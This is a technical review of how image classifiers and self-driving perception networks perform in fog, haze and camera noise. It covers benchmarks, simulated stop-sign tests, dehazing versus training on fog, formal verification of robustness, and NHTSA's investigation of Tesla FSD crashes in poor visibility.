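Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) built the closest driving equivalent of ImageNet-C in *CURE-TSR*. They cropped more than two million images of 14 types of sign from video, some recorded in Belgium and some made with a game engine. The set has 12 kinds of corruption at five levels. They trained a small convolutional network on 7,292 clear images of real signs and tested it on 3,334 images for each kind and level of corruption.

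The network's accuracy stayed fairly steady across haze levels but fell roughly linearly as noise increased. Temel and colleagues normalised the pixel values before classification, which may explain part of the difference. They credit this step for the network's tolerance of darkening. If the normalisation uses each image's own mean and spread, it can also undo haze on a cropped sign, because the whole sign is at one distance.

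Temel and colleagues' haze also differs from the standard formula. They made it with video-editing software, combining a partly opaque gradient with a blur and changes of exposure, brightness and contrast. They moved the gradient by hand from frame to frame to give a sense of depth. The standard formula has no blur, so a network could fail in this haze because of the blur rather than the reduced contrast. The five levels also don't correspond to visibilities in metres.

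Temel and colleagues also tried adding corrupted images to the training set. Adding corrupted copies of real signs already in the set lowered average accuracy by about half a point. Adding simulated signs with the same corruptions raised average accuracy by 2.2 points and accuracy in haze by 3.5, although none of the added images had haze. The researchers suggest that haze resembles blur and overexposure, which the added images included. But accuracy also rose by about 3 points on shadows and dirty lenses, so the new views of signs may have mattered more than the corruptions.

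A later study found much larger losses in the same haze. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) gives classification accuracy at the three heaviest levels.

| Training | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on clear and level 2 images | 55.2% | 54.0% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial, on clear and level 2 images | 83.8% | 63.1% | 53.4% |
| Model-based | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.1% |

Model-based training has two stages. In the first, a network G learns to turn clear signs into hazy ones. It learns from clear and level 2 images without labels, and the two groups don't have to show the same signs. Eight numbers, written together as δ, control how the added haze looks. In the second stage, G makes ten hazy versions of each clear training image x with random values of δ. The classifier then trains on the version it handles worst, together with the clear original. The aim is to find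 the weights w that minimise the average of

max over δ of ℓ(G(x, δ), y; w)

where y is the correct label and ℓ measures the classifier's error.

At level 5, this gained 22.6 points over ordinary training and 16.7 over adversarial training, even though both used labelled level 2 images. In the most severe snow, the gains were 9.8 and 8.9 points. Accuracy in haze still fell by 14 points between levels 3 and 5.

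The ordinary network's 55.2% at level 3 is surprisingly low. It had trained on level 2 haze, which the paper describes as only slightly milder, and the small network that Temel and colleagues trained on clear images alone performed fairly steadily across levels. Some of the 22.6 points may therefore come from a weak baseline. Adversarial training gained almost 29 points at level 3, whereas Yin and colleagues found that it made a network worse at low contrast. Either the effect depends on the images or the networks differed in some other way, and the single scores in the table can't show which.

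The same approach also raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on 50 ImageNet categories from 8.7% to 24.6% in ImageNet-C's fog, from 41.1% to 50.0% at low contrast, and from 8.4% to 23.2% with both corruptions. However, G was trained on ImageNet-C's corrupted images of ten other categories, which the benchmark's rules forbid. A car manufacturer is not bound by those rules and can collect hazy images for training, but it will not know in advance exactly what haze its cars will encounter.

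### Stop signs at stopping distance

A car has to recognise a stop sign while there is still room to stop. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, turned this into a detection test at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They calculate stopping distance in metres as

s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f)

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyres and road. At 30 mph (48 km/h) with a reaction time of one second, a car needs about 26 m on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 m on wet asphalt (f = 0.25).

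In one study, researchers drove a simulated car toward a stop sign at 30 mph in the CARLA driving simulator and ran five ready-made detectors on its camera images. The detectors passed if their average confidence that there was a stop sign reached 0.75 by the time the car was 25.55 m from the sign and stayed at or above that level. The first set of tests covered all 972 combinations of three settings each for cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction, and four degrees of obstruction. Among the weather settings, fog and sun height mattered most. As fog density rose from 0 to 67% on the simulator's scale, the confidence of one detector, YOLOv8, fell whether or not something blocked the sign.

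A second set used harsher conditions. In the worst fog example, average confidence was 0.02 at the stopping distance and passed 0.75 only 11 to 12 m from the sign. The sun was also low in this example, and the sign's colour, contrast and texture had been altered. In another scenario, with the altered sign, a high sun and no fog, confidence at the stopping distance was about 0.40. It was also about 0.40 in a third, with no fog and the sun set to 10° below the horizon. Fog therefore probably caused most of the drop from 0.40 to 0.02, though these are three individual runs and the position of the sun differed in each.

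The pass mark is lenient for fog because the test always uses the dry-road distance of 26 m. On a wet road, the detectors would need to be confident at 51 m. With a visibility of 100 m, a sign keeps 46% of its contrast at 26 m but only 22% at 51 m.

The simulated car kept a constant speed regardless of the detectors' output, so the study measures detection, not braking. Vassilev and colleagues also drove a real car toward a stop sign with a person standing partly in front of it. At 25 mph, the average confidence at the stopping distance was close to zero. These road trials support the simulated results on obstruction but did not include fog.

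### Vision-language and driving models

In *DRIVE-C*, Aher (2026) applied 12 corruptions, including fog and sensor noise, at five severities to ten short clips of driving in Michigan, producing 600 corrupted clips. The clips have no object labels, so they can't be used on their own to measure classification or detection. Aher instead tested whether a network could estimate the health of the camera, using a score calculated from the type and severity of the corruption. The correlation between estimated and true scores was 0.34 over all clips but −0.16 for noise, so a car that relied on this network would get no useful warning of a noisy camera.

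Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, tested CLIP on classifying road pictures as hazardous or safe. The model compares each picture with phrases for hazards, such as a cyclist in the lane, and phrases for safe scenes, such as an empty intersection. A picture is classified as hazardous if its best match is a hazard phrase. On 2,000 pictures, added fog changed the classification in 10.8% of cases, compared with 15.4% for low light, 16.2% for Gaussian blur and 24.2% for motion blur.

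Fog changed the verdict from safe to hazard for 5.8% of pictures and from hazard to safe for 5.1%. Gaussian blur changed it from hazard to safe much more often (13.5%) than from safe to hazard (2.7%). That is a reason not to suppress camera noise by heavily blurring the whole picture, although Richards's blurs were often much stronger than the filters in blur-pooling. These rates compare each verdict with the one on the clean picture, which may itself have been wrong. Richards did not test noise or reduced contrast.

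Liu and colleagues linked falls in a network's accuracy to the movement of its embeddings, but the movement of an individual picture's embedding is a poor predictor of the change in its hazard score. In fog, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.35.

The test closest to actual driving is in *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026). *Lost in Fog* studies Alpamayo R1, a model with 10 billion parameters that takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, plans a path of 64 points over the next 6.4 seconds, and writes a short explanation. It compares the model's paths with those the cars took in 1,996 recorded scenes. The noise levels below are on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

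| Corruption | Average distance from the real path | Explanations that changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 m | – |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 16.9% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 33.8% |
| Noise, σ = 0.04 | 2.01 m | 18.1% |
| Noise, σ = 0.12 | 2.07 m | 35.0% |
| Noise, σ = 0.20 | 2.16 m | 45.4% |
| Noise, σ = 0.27 | 2.30 m | 52.7% |

The strongest noise, slightly above ImageNet-C's fourth severity, raised the average error by 15%. Heavy fog raised it by less than 5%. Priyadershi and Frtunikj fit a straight line to the errors at the four noise levels and offer it as a formula for assessing risk. But the error grows faster as the noise increases, rising by 0.06 m between the first two levels and by about 0.15 m between the last two, so a straight line would underestimate the error under stronger noise.

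Individual paths changed more than the small averages suggest. In scenes where a corruption changed the explanation, the path moved by 21.8 m on average, against 4.1 m where the explanation stayed the same. These figures are the square root of the sum of the squared shifts of all 64 points, so dividing by √64 = 8 gives a typical shift of 2.7 m per point in the first case and 0.5 m in the second. A 2.7 m shift could take the car across most of a lane, or it could mean that the car brakes a little earlier. In heavy fog, 47% of paths moved by more than about 0.6 m per point. Some moved toward the real path and others away from it, so the average error could stay almost the same.

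This test is easier than driving. The model always received the car's true recent motion, which image noise does not affect. It also never steered the car, so one bad plan could not put the car in a worse position for the next. The two fog settings are only loosely calibrated. The paper equates them with visibilities of about 500 m and 100 m, which would require a fivefold difference in the scattering coefficient, but the coefficients are 0.3 and 0.7.

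Cleaning up the pictures first did little for this model. Six standard preprocessing methods gave no statistically significant improvement.

Earlier video frames may be more useful. *RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that combine images from a car's cameras into a map seen from above. In noise, a network that used only the current frame scored 15.5 out of 100 for the overlap between predicted and true vehicle areas. A version that predicted the current map from earlier frames and the car's motion scored 30.1. Noise changes from frame to frame, so several frames together contain more information than any one of them. Averaging over time would not restore the contrast lost to fog, which looks much the same in every frame.

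### Removing the fog or training on it

Developers can remove fog from pictures before they reach the network, or train the network on foggy pictures. Pei, Huang and colleagues (2018) compared the two approaches in *Does Haze Removal Help CNN-based Image Classification?*, using general photographs in 257 categories. They estimated the distance of every pixel from the camera and used the standard formula to add haze at five densities.

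In the thickest haze, the accuracy of an AlexNet trained on clear pictures fell from 71.7% to 21.7%. The best of eight haze-removal methods raised it to 42.5%. Training on equally hazy pictures, with no haze removal, gave 51.9%. Removing haze from both the training and the test pictures gave about the same accuracy as leaving it in both.

Pei and colleagues' explanation is that haze removal adds no information to a picture. It helps a network trained on clear pictures because it brings pixel values closer to those in its training data. A network trained on hazy pictures has already adapted to the faded values.

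One of the methods, the dark channel prior, shows what haze removal can and can't do. In a clear outdoor picture, most small patches contain a pixel that is almost black in at least one colour. If such a pixel is grey instead, its brightness comes almost entirely from the veil, A·(1 − t). Once the method has estimated the airlight A, it can therefore calculate the transmission as

t ≈ 1 − (darkest value in the patch)/A

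It then subtracts the veil and divides by t. If only 5% of the contrast is left, the division multiplies both the contrast and any noise or rounding error by 20.

In *FogDrive*, Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) ran a similar comparison for detection. They used CARLA to make 666 driving scenes, each in clear weather and in three densities of fog. The simulator supplies the exact distance of every pixel, so the fog thickens correctly with distance. The detector, a version of YOLOv8, had to find vehicles up to 100 m away. The scores below are mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the vehicles or raises fewer false alarms. The maximum is 1, and a detection counts if its box overlaps the true one enough.

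| Visibility | Contrast left at 50 m | Trained on clear images | Fog removed by dark channel prior | Fog removed by DehazeFormer | Trained on the same fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 0.692 | – | – | – |
| 165 m | 41% | 0.561 | 0.627 | 0.585 | 0.693 |
| 100 m | 22% | 0.459 | 0.557 | 0.501 | 0.716 |
| 50 m | 5% | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.327 | 0.647 |

The detector trained on clear images lost 19% of its score in the lightest fog and 61% in the densest. Most of this loss came from missed vehicles. Between clear weather and the densest fog, its recall (the share of vehicles it found) fell from 0.62 to 0.25, while its precision (the share of its detections that were correct) fell only from 0.81 to 0.69.

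The dark channel prior, a 2009 method that needs no training, recovered 40% to 50% of the lost score. Training on fog recovered all of it at 165 m and nearly 90% at 50 m. At 100 m, the detector trained on fog scored slightly higher than the original did in clear weather. Panwar and colleagues suggest that fog hides distracting background while leaving vehicles within 100 m just visible. That is plausible, but a difference of 0.024 between single training runs could also be due to chance.

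A better-looking restored picture doesn't necessarily improve detection. Panwar and colleagues also trained a version of DehazeFormer, a neural network for haze removal, on their own scenes. By standard measures of image quality, it restored the clear picture far more faithfully than the dark channel prior, but it gave no better detection. On one of those measures, structural similarity, the dark channel prior's output scored worse than the original foggy picture. Pei and colleagues also found little consistent relationship between image quality and classification accuracy.

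*DFR-TSD* (2020) reaches a different conclusion for detecting traffic signs, using the videos from which Temel and colleagues cropped their images. Its system restores the picture, finds the signs and then classifies them. It had better precision and recall than two standard detectors trained on both clear and corrupted images. But its detector also had a different design, so the comparison doesn't show how much the restoration contributed. The haze in those videos was also generated by a fixed software procedure, which a restoration network could learn to reverse more easily than real haze.

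### A separate detector for each density

Panwar and colleagues trained a separate YOLOv8 detector for each fog density. A car would have to estimate the density to choose the right detector, so it matters how well a detector works in fog it was not trained on. Chaar and Weidl (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling*, tested this on street pictures from Waymo, a self-driving car company. They estimated distances with a neural network, added fog at four densities and trained a YOLOv12 detector on each.

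Their "light fog" has a visibility of about 100 m, a level Panwar and colleagues call moderate, and their heaviest fog has a visibility of about 25 m. The table shows how each detector did in clear weather and in the heaviest fog.

| Visibility in training images | Recall, clear weather | Recall, heaviest fog | Mean average precision, heaviest fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.363 | 0.076 | 0.141 |
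| 100 m | 0.346 | 0.225 | 0.267 |
| 50 m | 0.307 | 0.242 | 0.293 |
| 33 m | 0.283 | 0.254 | 0.295 |
| 25 m | 0.224 | 0.232 | 0.265 |

Chaar and Weidl emphasise that training the detector on the heaviest fog raised its recall there from 0.076 to 0.232. Training on the lightest fog raised it to 0.225, which is 96% of the same gain, and lowered recall in clear weather by only 0.017. The detectors trained at 33 and 50 m did better in the heaviest fog than the one trained on it. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on fog at all rather than from matching its density. Chaar and Weidl conclude that three detectors, for clear weather, light fog and moderate fog, may be enough, but these figures suggest that a single detector trained on light fog would do nearly as well.

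The low recall in the heaviest fog is partly unavoidable. When visibility is 25 m, a black object and a white one 46 m away differ by only one brightness level in an ordinary image file. Objects farther away are practically invisible, but the test counts every object up to 100 m away. Images with labelled but invisible objects are also poor training data, which may be why the detector trained on the heaviest fog did not perform best in it.

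Panwar and colleagues also found that training on a mix of fog densities worked well for detectors that use lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It gave the best score in five of six comparisons. In the sixth, a detector that combined lidar and cameras did best in the densest fog when trained on that fog alone.

### Recorded fog and simulated fog

All the driving results above come from fog that software added. Recorded fog is harder to test with because nobody can choose its density or repeat the same drive without it. According to Panwar and colleagues, ACDC has about 1,000 foggy street pictures, each with a clear reference picture. Seeing Through Fog covers about 10,000 km of driving in fog and snow, recorded with cameras, lidar and radar. In both datasets, fog density is uncalibrated, and foggy and clear recordings also differ in lighting and traffic, so a lower score in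 fog could have several causes.

A few results come from recorded fog. Pei and colleagues collected 4,610 real hazy photographs in 20 categories and again found that haze removal did not clearly help a classifier trained on hazy pictures. The advantage of training on haze therefore doesn't depend on the haze being artificial. Saikia and colleagues' specialist networks did slightly better than ordinary ones on cropped objects but not in whole scenes. Chaar and Weidl cite a score of 76.69 in heavy fog for a detector that combines two kinds of camera with lidar and radar, so the score doesn't show how well a camera would do alone.

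None of these studies ranked the same set of networks on matched simulated and recorded fog. There are good reasons to expect the rankings to differ, and one of them bears directly on blur-pooling. A real camera adds its noise n after the light has passed through the fog:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t) + n

Software that adds fog to a finished photograph starts with a picture that already contains the noise, and fades it along with everything else:

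I = (J + n)·t + A·(1 − t)

In the earlier example, the dark coat and the wall differ by 0.40 in clear air, with noise of 0.08. At 50 m in real 100 m fog, the difference falls to 0.09, about 1.1 times the noise. In the simulated version, the noise shrinks as well, to 0.018, so the difference is still 5 times the noise, as in clear air. Only rounding in the simulated image file makes the distant coat harder to separate from the wall.

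Simulated fog of this kind favours methods that stretch the contrast, because stretching restores an almost noise-free picture. It understates the value of a filter, which helps when contrast is close to the noise level. The ranking of two networks could therefore reverse between simulated and recorded fog. The same error may make training on fog look more effective than it is. In FogDrive's densest fog, a brightness difference of 0.40 shrinks to 0.02 at 50 m, or five brightness levels. A detector can learn to use five levels in a simulated picture, but modest sensor noise could hide them in a real one.

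ImageNet-C's fog has this error too, but its textured cloud favours filters, so the benchmark may overstate or understate filters' value in real fog.

Other differences affect detectors more generally. Thick fog blurs outlines because some light scatters several times and reaches the camera from a slightly wrong direction, which the standard formula leaves out. The formula also uses a single value of A, which is unrealistic at night, when half of FogDrive's scenes take place. When software estimates distances from a single picture, as Chaar and Weidl's does, its errors put too much or too little fog on an object. A detector trained on such pictures can learn to rely on those errors, which would help it only in tests that use the same software. Panwar and colleagues recommend checking any result from their simulated scenes against real measurements.

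### Blur-pooling on driving images

None of these driving studies compared the same detector or sign classifier trained with and without blur-pooling, in both noise and fog. Researchers would need that comparison to find out directly whether the filters' benchmark gains carry over to driving. Hossain and colleagues give the self-driving car as a reason for reducing aliasing, because a car's labels for an object should not flip between video frames, but they measured robustness to corruption on ImageNet photographs. Zou and colleagues tested their content-adaptive filters on Cityscapes, a set of European street scenes photographed in good weather, so their result doesn't cover fog. The claim that blur-pooling makes a car's vision more robust to haze or noise therefore rests on theory and on tests with ordinary photographs.

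The driving results suggest that such a test should compare two detectors trained on fog, one with filters and one without. Training on fog recovered most or all of the detection score that fog had removed, whereas blur-pooling gained at most 2.8 points in Zhang's test on ImageNet-C's fog. These are different measures, but a developer would clearly start by adding fog to the training images. The test should use recorded fog, or simulated fog with the noise added afterwards, because fading the noise along with the picture would hide much of what a filter can do.

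A test should also separate near objects from far ones. FogDrive's camera images are 1,280 pixels wide and cover an angle of 100°, so a car 1.8 m wide spans about 19 pixels at 50 m and 10 pixels at 100 m. After a network halves the resolution three times, the nearer car is only two or three values wide and the farther one about one. Objects in ImageNet are usually much larger. A filter can make very small objects harder to distinguish from noise, and haze most fades the farthest objects, which also appear smallest. Blur-pooling could therefore help a detector find a nearby car in noise but make it miss a distant one in fog.

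## Formal verification of tolerance to haze, contrast change and noise

A test in fog covers only the densities tried, and FogDrive has three. A formal proof covers every density from zero up to some limit for a given photograph, so it can rule out errors between the tested levels.

In *DeepCert*, Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) added uniform haze to a small photograph of a truck. Their network classified the truck correctly in clear air, as a car when the haze had removed 7% of the contrast, correctly again at 18%, and as a bird at 36.5%. Testing found only the last error. The test was a binary search, which tries the middle of a range, then searches the upper half if the classification is right and the lower half if it is wrong. The network was right at 25%, so the search never checked lower levels. An attempt at a formal proof found the error at 7%.

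### How a proof works

Paterson and colleagues write the standard haze formula as

x′ = (1 − ε)·x + ε·C

where x is a pixel's value in clear air, C is the colour of the haze and ε is the share of the contrast lost, which is 1 − t. They use one ε for the whole picture.

As ε rises, every pixel value changes linearly. Convolutions preserve this linearity, and ReLU adds a bend wherever its input crosses zero. For the coat's edge and the threshold of 0.10 in the earlier example, the output in haze is 0.40·(1 − ε) − 0.10 or zero, whichever is larger. It falls steadily, reaches zero at ε = 0.75 and stays there. Each category's final score is likewise made up of straight segments.

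To prove that the network tolerates haze up to a level p, a program called a verifier looks for any ε between 0 and p at which a wrong category scores at least as high as the right one. Paterson and colleagues used a verifier called Marabou, which, given enough time, either finds such an ε or proves that none exists. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of ReLUs, so they ran Marabou only on their smallest networks.

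### DeepCert on speed-limit signs

DeepCert also has formulas for contrast and blur, but Paterson and colleagues only tested those and did not prove anything about them. The blur replaces each pixel with a Gaussian-weighted average of its neighbours, with a width proportional to ε. The contrast formula is

x′ = (x − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε), cut off at 0 and 1

With k = 1/(1 − ε), this formula becomes 0.5 + k·(x − 0.5), which increases the contrast. The results for it therefore don't apply to faded pictures, but the haze formula covers those if C is the picture's mean colour.

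Six networks were trained on 32-pixel photographs of seven German speed-limit signs. The network with the highest accuracy on clean photographs, 98.8%, fell behind one with 98.4% once haze had removed about 70% of the contrast. Among the four networks without convolutions, the one with the highest clean accuracy lost its lead even in light haze.

Both convolutional networks seemed almost unaffected by haze on 50 km/h signs. Because they classify a blank picture as a 50 km/h sign, haze cannot make them misclassify one. High tolerance for one category can just mean that the network outputs that category by default.

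The proofs covered two small networks and 30 photographs of one type of sign. For all 30, the proof and the test gave the same limit. For six of the photographs, Paterson and colleagues list the lowest levels of haze and worst-case noise that cause an error. Worst-case noise may change each pixel by up to the stated amount, in whichever direction does the most harm.

| Photograph | Haze, network 1A (81.6% clean accuracy) | Haze, network 1B (84.7%) | Noise, 1A | Noise, 1B |
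|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.623 | 0.525 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| 114 | 0.451 | 0.225 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 47 | 0.592 | 0.752 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 52 | 0.830 | 0.654 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.764 | 0.713 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 15 | 0.760 | 0.810 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The more accurate network tolerates less haze on four of the six photographs. On photograph 114, it fails at half the haze level at which the other network fails. In fog with 100 m visibility, it would misread the sign from 8.5 m away, and the other network from 20 m. Noise tolerance doesn't reliably predict haze tolerance either, since 1B withstands more noise than 1A on photographs 4 and 52 but less haze. Six selected photographs can't show how often these mismatches occur, but they do show that neither accuracy on clean images nor a proof of noise tolerance can replace a check in haze.

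### Contrast and noise on the runway

Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) proved results for contrast in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*. Their network, an Airbus prototype with about 8,000 ReLUs, sorts 32-pixel grey images into aircraft, vehicles, people and empty scenes. It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly, and they tried to prove that each of those classifications would stay the same if the contrast changed by a factor c.

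| Range of c | ImageNet-C severity with the same lowest c | Images proved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.1 | – | 96% |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | – | 73% |
| 0.4 to 1.6 | 1 | 59% |
| 0.3 to 1.7 | 2 | 43% |
| 0.2 to 1.8 | 3 | 27% |
| 0.1 to 1.9 | 4 | 21% |

These percentages are probably too low for faded images alone. Each range also includes increased contrast, and the formula doesn't limit pixel values, so an image can fail because of pixels brighter than white, which no camera could record. The formula also shifts every image toward the same dark grey, 0.2585, instead of toward that image's own mean.

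For worst-case noise of up to 0.05 per pixel, Elboher and colleagues proved the network robust on 235 of 1,097 images, found counterexamples for 325 and left 537 undecided. They conclude that the network is considerably more vulnerable to noise than to contrast, but the comparison is uneven. A contrast change varies one number, whereas worst-case noise varies 1,024, all chosen to cause an error. Random noise of the same size is much less harmful. However, the 0.05 limit is low, because even ImageNet-C's mildest noise exceeds it at about half the pixels.

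They could not combine contrast change with noise, because scaling a noisy image multiplies two unknowns and the verifier can only handle linear formulas. Real fog is easier in this respect because the sensor adds its noise after the fog has faded the image, so a verifier could in principle handle fog and noise together. The search would still be hard, because it would involve one unknown for the fog and one for the noise in each pixel.

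### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing does not analyse the network's layers at all, so it works for networks of ImageNet size. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, extend it from noise to changes such as brightness and contrast. (This is not the Li of the wavelet study.)

For brightness, the smoothed classifier makes many copies of a picture and adds a random amount to each, the same for every pixel. The amounts come from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. It then returns the category with the highest average probability. If the camera has already brightened the picture by b, the random amounts centre on b instead of zero. But the two distributions overlap, so most copies could have come from either picture, and the averages can change only so much. If the top category averages at least p_A and every other at most p_B, the answer cannot change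 as long as

|b| < (τ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With τ = 0.4, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the answer is guaranteed not to change for any brightness shift of up to 0.51 on the 0-to-1 scale. The condition for contrast is similar but longer, because changing the contrast also rescales the random brightness.

Li and colleagues tested a smoothed classifier on 500 ImageNet photographs. For 61.4% of them, it gave the correct label and was certified to keep it under any combination of contrast and brightness changes of up to 40%. An ordinary network had 74.4% accuracy on the clean photographs, but its accuracy fell to zero when an attacker chose changes from the same range. On CIFAR-10, the certified share was 82.4%.

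More smoothing usually reduces clean accuracy. For contrast changes alone, raising the standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.5 increased the certified share from 58.4% to 65.0% but lowered clean accuracy from 72.8% to 68.6%.

Li and colleagues' guarantee covers some haze, although they did not study it. They describe contrast and brightness changes as (1 + c)·x + b, and uniform haze with a grey airlight has this form, with 1 + c = t and b = A·(1 − t). The 61.4% figure therefore applies to any such haze that leaves at least 60% of the contrast, as the 100 m fog does for an object up to 17 m away. ImageNet-C's mildest fog leaves only 40% of the contrast. Haze never pushes a pixel value past black or white, so it doesn't matter here that the formula ignores the cut-off at those limits.

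The guarantee is statistical because nobody can compute the average probabilities exactly. Li and colleagues estimate them from 100,000 random copies of each photograph, and accept a 0.1% risk per photograph that the estimate is too favourable and the certificate false. The guarantee also describes an ideal classifier that averages over infinitely many copies. A car could use only a limited number for each frame, which adds computation and some chance that its answer differs from the ideal classifier's.

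For pixel noise, the same formula gives the largest total change the guarantee covers, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes over all pixels and colours. With smoothing noise of 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, this limit is 1.2. ImageNet-C's mildest noise measures about 31 on a 224-pixel colour photograph, far too large for a guarantee of this kind to cover.

A more suitable goal for random noise is probabilistic robustness (*PRoA*, 2022), which requires the answer to be right with high probability rather than in every case. If a network makes no errors on 10,000 random noisy copies of a photograph, we can be 99.9% confident that its error rate for that photograph and that type of noise is below 0.07%.

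A classifier with a better certificate can still be less accurate on a benchmark. At ImageNet-C's highest severity, the smoothed classifier's accuracy was 21.9%, compared with 18.3% for an ordinary network and 25.7% for one trained with AugMix. Yet Li and colleagues certified 32.8% of photographs for the smoothed classifier against a mixture of blur, shifts, and changes in brightness and contrast, and none for the AugMix network. The AugMix network may still resist many of those changes, because a score of zero means only that the method could not prove that it does.

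### Larger networks and more realistic fog

Exact proofs are now possible for networks of ordinary size if the corruption has only one parameter. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, verified a ResNet-18 with 11.7 million weights on 50 CIFAR-10 photographs. A single number, z, sets how far each photograph is blended into a blurred copy. The verifier can then split the range of z into short intervals and check each separately, which doesn't work well when thousands of pixels vary independently.

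Brückner and Lomuscio proved 46 of the 50 answers safe under a 3-wide box blur at up to a fifth of full strength. At up to full strength, they proved 32 safe, and with a 9-wide blur they proved 10. The verifier found a counterexample for each remaining photograph. An older method that covers every possible 3-wide blur at once proved none of the answers safe for this network. Brückner and Lomuscio did not include haze, but their approach should work for uniform haze, which also blends a picture with a fixed image.

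In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) render each view twice in CARLA, in clear air and in fog, and prove results for every blend of the two. Each pixel fades by its own amount, so they don't have to assume uniform haze. They first tried the standard haze formula, which reproduced CARLA's fog fairly well, but their networks reacted far more strongly to it than to the rendered fog, so a proof based on the formula may not hold even for another simulation of fog.

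Blending a clear image with a fully fogged one leaves too much contrast at intermediate fog strengths. If full fog leaves 10% of a distant object's contrast, an equal blend leaves 55%, whereas fog of half the density would leave 32%.

The networks steer a car rather than classify images, and the largest has about 102,000 ReLUs. The proof bounds the average steering shift that fog can cause along the road, as a fraction of a tolerance calculated from the lane width. For one network trained only in clear weather, the shift was 0.69 of the tolerance in full fog but 1.01 times the tolerance at 41% of full strength, so checking only full fog would have missed this failure.

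However, the simulated car left its lane on every lap in full fog, even though the calculated shift was within the tolerance. Ghalan and colleagues attribute this to the worse result at 41% strength, but the laps did not use that strength. More likely, the average shift in steering does not capture everything that takes a car out of its lane, so a car can be unsafe even when a correct proof shows that this shift is within the tolerance.

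Another way to avoid the formula is to train a generative network to add fog and then verify that network and the classifier together, as *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) does on CIFAR-10. The proof applies to real fog only to the extent that the generated fog resembles it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) recommends that people inspect the generated changes and any counterexamples.

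All these classification guarantees apply to individual photographs. Proving 59% of a test set safe suggests that a similar share of new photographs from the same source would be safe, but does not guarantee that any particular one is. A proof also does not strictly cover the picture that a camera saves, because image files round each value by up to 0.002. Worst-case noise of that size was enough to change the classification by DeepCert's network 1A of two of the six photographs above. Networks also round their own calculations, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, note that this can change the result for borderline inputs.

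### Verifying an anti-aliased network

None of these studies verified an anti-aliased network, although existing software can handle one. The winning verifier in the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe supports convolutions, skip connections and both kinds of pooling, and blur-pooling is a convolution with fixed weights.

Placing the blur after ReLU, as Zhang does, makes a proof take more computation because the verifier has to handle four times as many ReLUs at each strided convolution. The number of ReLUs stays the same if the blur comes before ReLU, as in Vasconcelos and colleagues' order.

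A proof against worst-case noise would also understate the benefit of the filters. They reduce random noise because positive and negative errors partly cancel. Worst-case noise can push every pixel in the same direction, and since a filter's weights are positive and sum to one, its output can then be wrong by as much as its input. To measure how much blur-pooling helps with camera noise, a developer would need a probabilistic guarantee for random noise, with and without the filters. An exact proof is better suited to haze, because a single number sets the haze level.

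## Crash investigations and safety requirements

Tests and proofs examine networks in conditions that researchers choose. Since October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating what happened in ordinary traffic when fog, dust or glare impaired the cameras of Tesla cars. Its documents show that the hazard is real and how it unfolds, but they provide much less information about which network designs are safer.

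### The investigation of Tesla

Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver assistance system, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. It perceives the road only through cameras. NHTSA learns of crashes involving such systems mainly through a standing order that requires manufacturers to report them.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles after four reports of Teslas crashing with FSD engaged after entering an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). One of the cars hit and killed a pedestrian. In March 2026, NHTSA raised the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, and lists six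 more incidents for review. This step could provide the basis for a recall, according to the trade newspaper Transport Topics.

The alleged defect is in Tesla's degradation detection system, software meant to detect when camera visibility is poor and alert the driver in time. Tesla introduced the software in mid-2021, when the company began to drop radar. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

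NHTSA found additional crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency's wording doesn't make clear whether this was true of all nine crashes. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes a similar near miss in fog. The driver, who is the only source for the account, said that FSD failed to slow down for a railway crossing while a train was passing.

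Tesla has since updated the degradation detector. It began developing the update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and it had concerns about both the original and updated versions.

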